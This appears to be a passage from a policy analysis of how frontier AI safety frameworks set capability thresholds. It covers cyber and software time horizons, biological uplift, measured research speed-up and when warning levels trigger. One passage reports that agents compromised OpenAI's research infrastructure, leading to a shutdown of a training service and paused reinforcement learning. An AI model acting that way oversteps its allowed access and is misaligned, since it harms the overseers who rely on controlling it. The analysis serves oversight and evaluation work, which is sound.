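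This is a development goal, not a danger threshold, but it shows that a definition can mention human time and still leave out the success rate and how much human direction is allowed. Extending METR's success curve from OpenAI's October figures for delegated tasks suggests that agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks without anyone stepping in. That may be enough to claim that a system can do such tasks, but it would fail a 50% pass mark. With human help, the rate would be higher. A company could settle the question by reporting its agents' success rate on tasks of 16 to 40 hours and the time people spent helping.

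### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI publishes 80% horizons for a set of self-contained cyber tasks. It has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

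In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software over roughly the same period.

The revision shortens the forecast for going from 16 minutes to 8 hours, which takes 4.9 doublings, from 39 months at the older rate to 23 at the newer one. Even 23 months may be too long, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts 8 hours or more. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them, and at the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

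Six tasks are too few to show that an agent meets a pass mark of 80%. An agent with a true success rate of only 61% on such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, an evaluator needs at least 14 independent tasks, and the agent has to solve every one. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, so it is uncertain how long they take people.

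AISI's two cyber ranges are closer to the frameworks' wording. Each is a simulated company network in which an agent must complete a whole chain of steps, though the agent starts with access and nobody defends the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the easier range in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the easier range in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed the harder range, so a company that tests only an early version of a model may miss a threshold that the finished version crosses.

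Skill tiers are another measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A skill tier is easier to relate to a kind of attacker than a horizon, but extrapolating from these results to a date for expert-level work requires knowing how far apart the tiers are.

AISI doesn't name a number of hours at which cyber ability becomes dangerous. It notes that its horizons don't show how models would do against defended systems, or when they will reach a given threshold.

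### Why biological thresholds rarely use hours

Biological thresholds usually describe the people who would gain a dangerous ability. Anthropic has one for AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, biological or chemical weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Another is for AI that could replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind fields with only hundreds of such specialists.

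Hours are a poor unit for setting danger thresholds for AI help with weapons. An AI that answers a question only specialists can answer removes a barrier, even if a specialist would need just 20 minutes. Laboratory work also involves a lot of waiting. An experiment that takes two weeks may need only a few hours of attention, and the waiting doesn't make it harder for a model to give advice. And evaluators can't time people making a weapon, so they have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills, or test knowledge separately.

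The natural measure is how much AI changes people's success rate. An evaluator can give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If 10% succeed without it and 25% with it, the evaluator needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The threshold would be a specified increase in the success rate for a particular kind of person. Choosing that increase still requires expert judgment about how success on the harmless task relates to the real danger.

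### How the anchor moves the date

Where a threshold is in hours, it's easy to calculate how much the choice of anchor matters. If a horizon H doubles every D months, it reaches a level L after D × log₂(L/H) months. Making the level f times as high, or the horizon f times as short, delays the crossing by

D × log₂ f

The table uses the doubling time of 3.6 months from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and both ends of its confidence interval.

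| Change in the anchor | Factor f | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 2.1 to 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People timed are consistently faster, by as much as people typically differ | 2.3 | 4 months | 3 to 6 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 5 | 8 months | 5 to 11 months |
| Computer use instead of software | 50 | 20 months | 12 to 28 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, and it could just as well make the date earlier. When several factors apply, they multiply and their delays add. For example, a threshold that requires 80% success at computer use is reached about 29 months later than one that requires 50% success at software tasks of the same length, so two companies could both set a threshold of 40 hours and mean dates more than two years apart.

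The formula assumes steady growth at the same rate in both cases. If growth is accelerating, the delays are shorter. If horizons in another domain double more slowly, as they did for self-driving, the gap keeps growing, so no fixed delay is right.

### Hours or measured speed-up

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is about the speed of progress itself, so measuring that speed is the most direct test, though it is hard to do precisely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results of METR staff's eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR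 guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The threshold is 2, so these results are too imprecise to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

The baseline matters as much as the new measurement. Suppose a company applied the same rule to METR's time horizons:

| Earlier doubling time | Speed-up if the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
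| 7 months (since 2019) | 1.9 times | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| 4 months (the fast period in 2024 and 2025) | 1.1 times | 0.8 to 1.9 |

Anthropic's wording calls for the fastest extended period without much help from AI. People could argue about whether the months before October 2025 qualify, since engineers were already using AI to write code.

Doubling the rate of progress may also require AI to make researchers far more than twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year, for a total of 9. Doubling the rate raises the yearly total to 81. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, or 3³, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments are equally important, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root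 of labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra's rough estimate is that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive.

If so, Anthropic's doubling and METR's tenfold speed-up of researchers are roughly the same threshold in different units. But the estimate depends heavily on how much labor contributes to research output. If output grew with labor to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling output would take only 4.8 times as much labor, rather than 9 times.

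Researchers' own estimates are quicker to collect. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the calculation. But METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers gained little or nothing from AI even on short tasks, although the best models' time horizons were already about an hour.

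That trial also gives a reason not to convert time horizons in hours into estimates of speed-up. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR says a proper conversion would need records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing the rest by hand. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take people longer to fix.

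Outsiders can measure a model's time horizon in hours, but only Anthropic has the data on its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A horizon can also be measured before a model has changed the pace of research, so it is better suited to an early warning, which would oblige the company to measure its speed-up and let an outside evaluator check the result. Using a number of hours as the danger threshold itself would require converting hours into speed-up, which nobody has yet done reliably.

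### Triggering too early or too late

Safeguards take time to build, so a warning level has to be lower than the danger threshold. Suppose a company considers a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, to be dangerous and needs 12 months to prepare. With a doubling time of D months, the warning level is

167 / 2^(12/D)

This gives a warning level of 51 hours if the horizon doubles every 7 months, but about 17 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. Across the confidence interval for the recent doubling time, the warning level ranges from 3 to 31 hours. A company that keeps using the old 7-month doubling time would set its warning level three times too high and have about six months to prepare instead of twelve. Testing delays shorten the preparation time further. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and in May 2026 it had no published horizon for several recent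 models, including GPT-5.5.

The company can also allow for errors in the anchor. If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, it should choose a level that models have a 90% chance of reaching before the danger arrives. If one standard deviation of the error is a factor of 2.3, the company should divide the level by another 2.9, which moves the trigger about five and a half months earlier.

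An early trigger can disrupt a company's work less than the company fears. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber abilities led to tighter security restrictions. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model therefore seems to do little to slow a company's research as a whole, and a threshold intended to do that would have to cover the other models too. These figures cover only one week and leave out the effects of delaying a product or reorganizing people's work.

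A false alarm can also lead to strict controls that keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems. If a company repeatedly announces a danger that doesn't appear, its staff may stop taking the threshold seriously.

A threshold that triggers too late is harder to correct than one that triggers too early. OpenAI added controls only after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, after discovering the compromise, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. A late trigger could matter even more for AI research, where Cotra argues that faster progress could produce models that speed up the research further.

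Anthropic tries to deal with this by wording its threshold to count expected as well as observed acceleration. In August, the company put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the private version of the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

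A company that counts expectations toward a threshold can act before benchmarks confirm the acceleration. By the time they do, the research behind those results is over. But outsiders can check an expectation only if they see the forecast, and Zinner points out that Anthropic named neither the models behind its forecast nor the size and timing of the speed-up. A company that triggers a threshold this way could publish its forecast as a range, along with the measurements that would show it was wrong.
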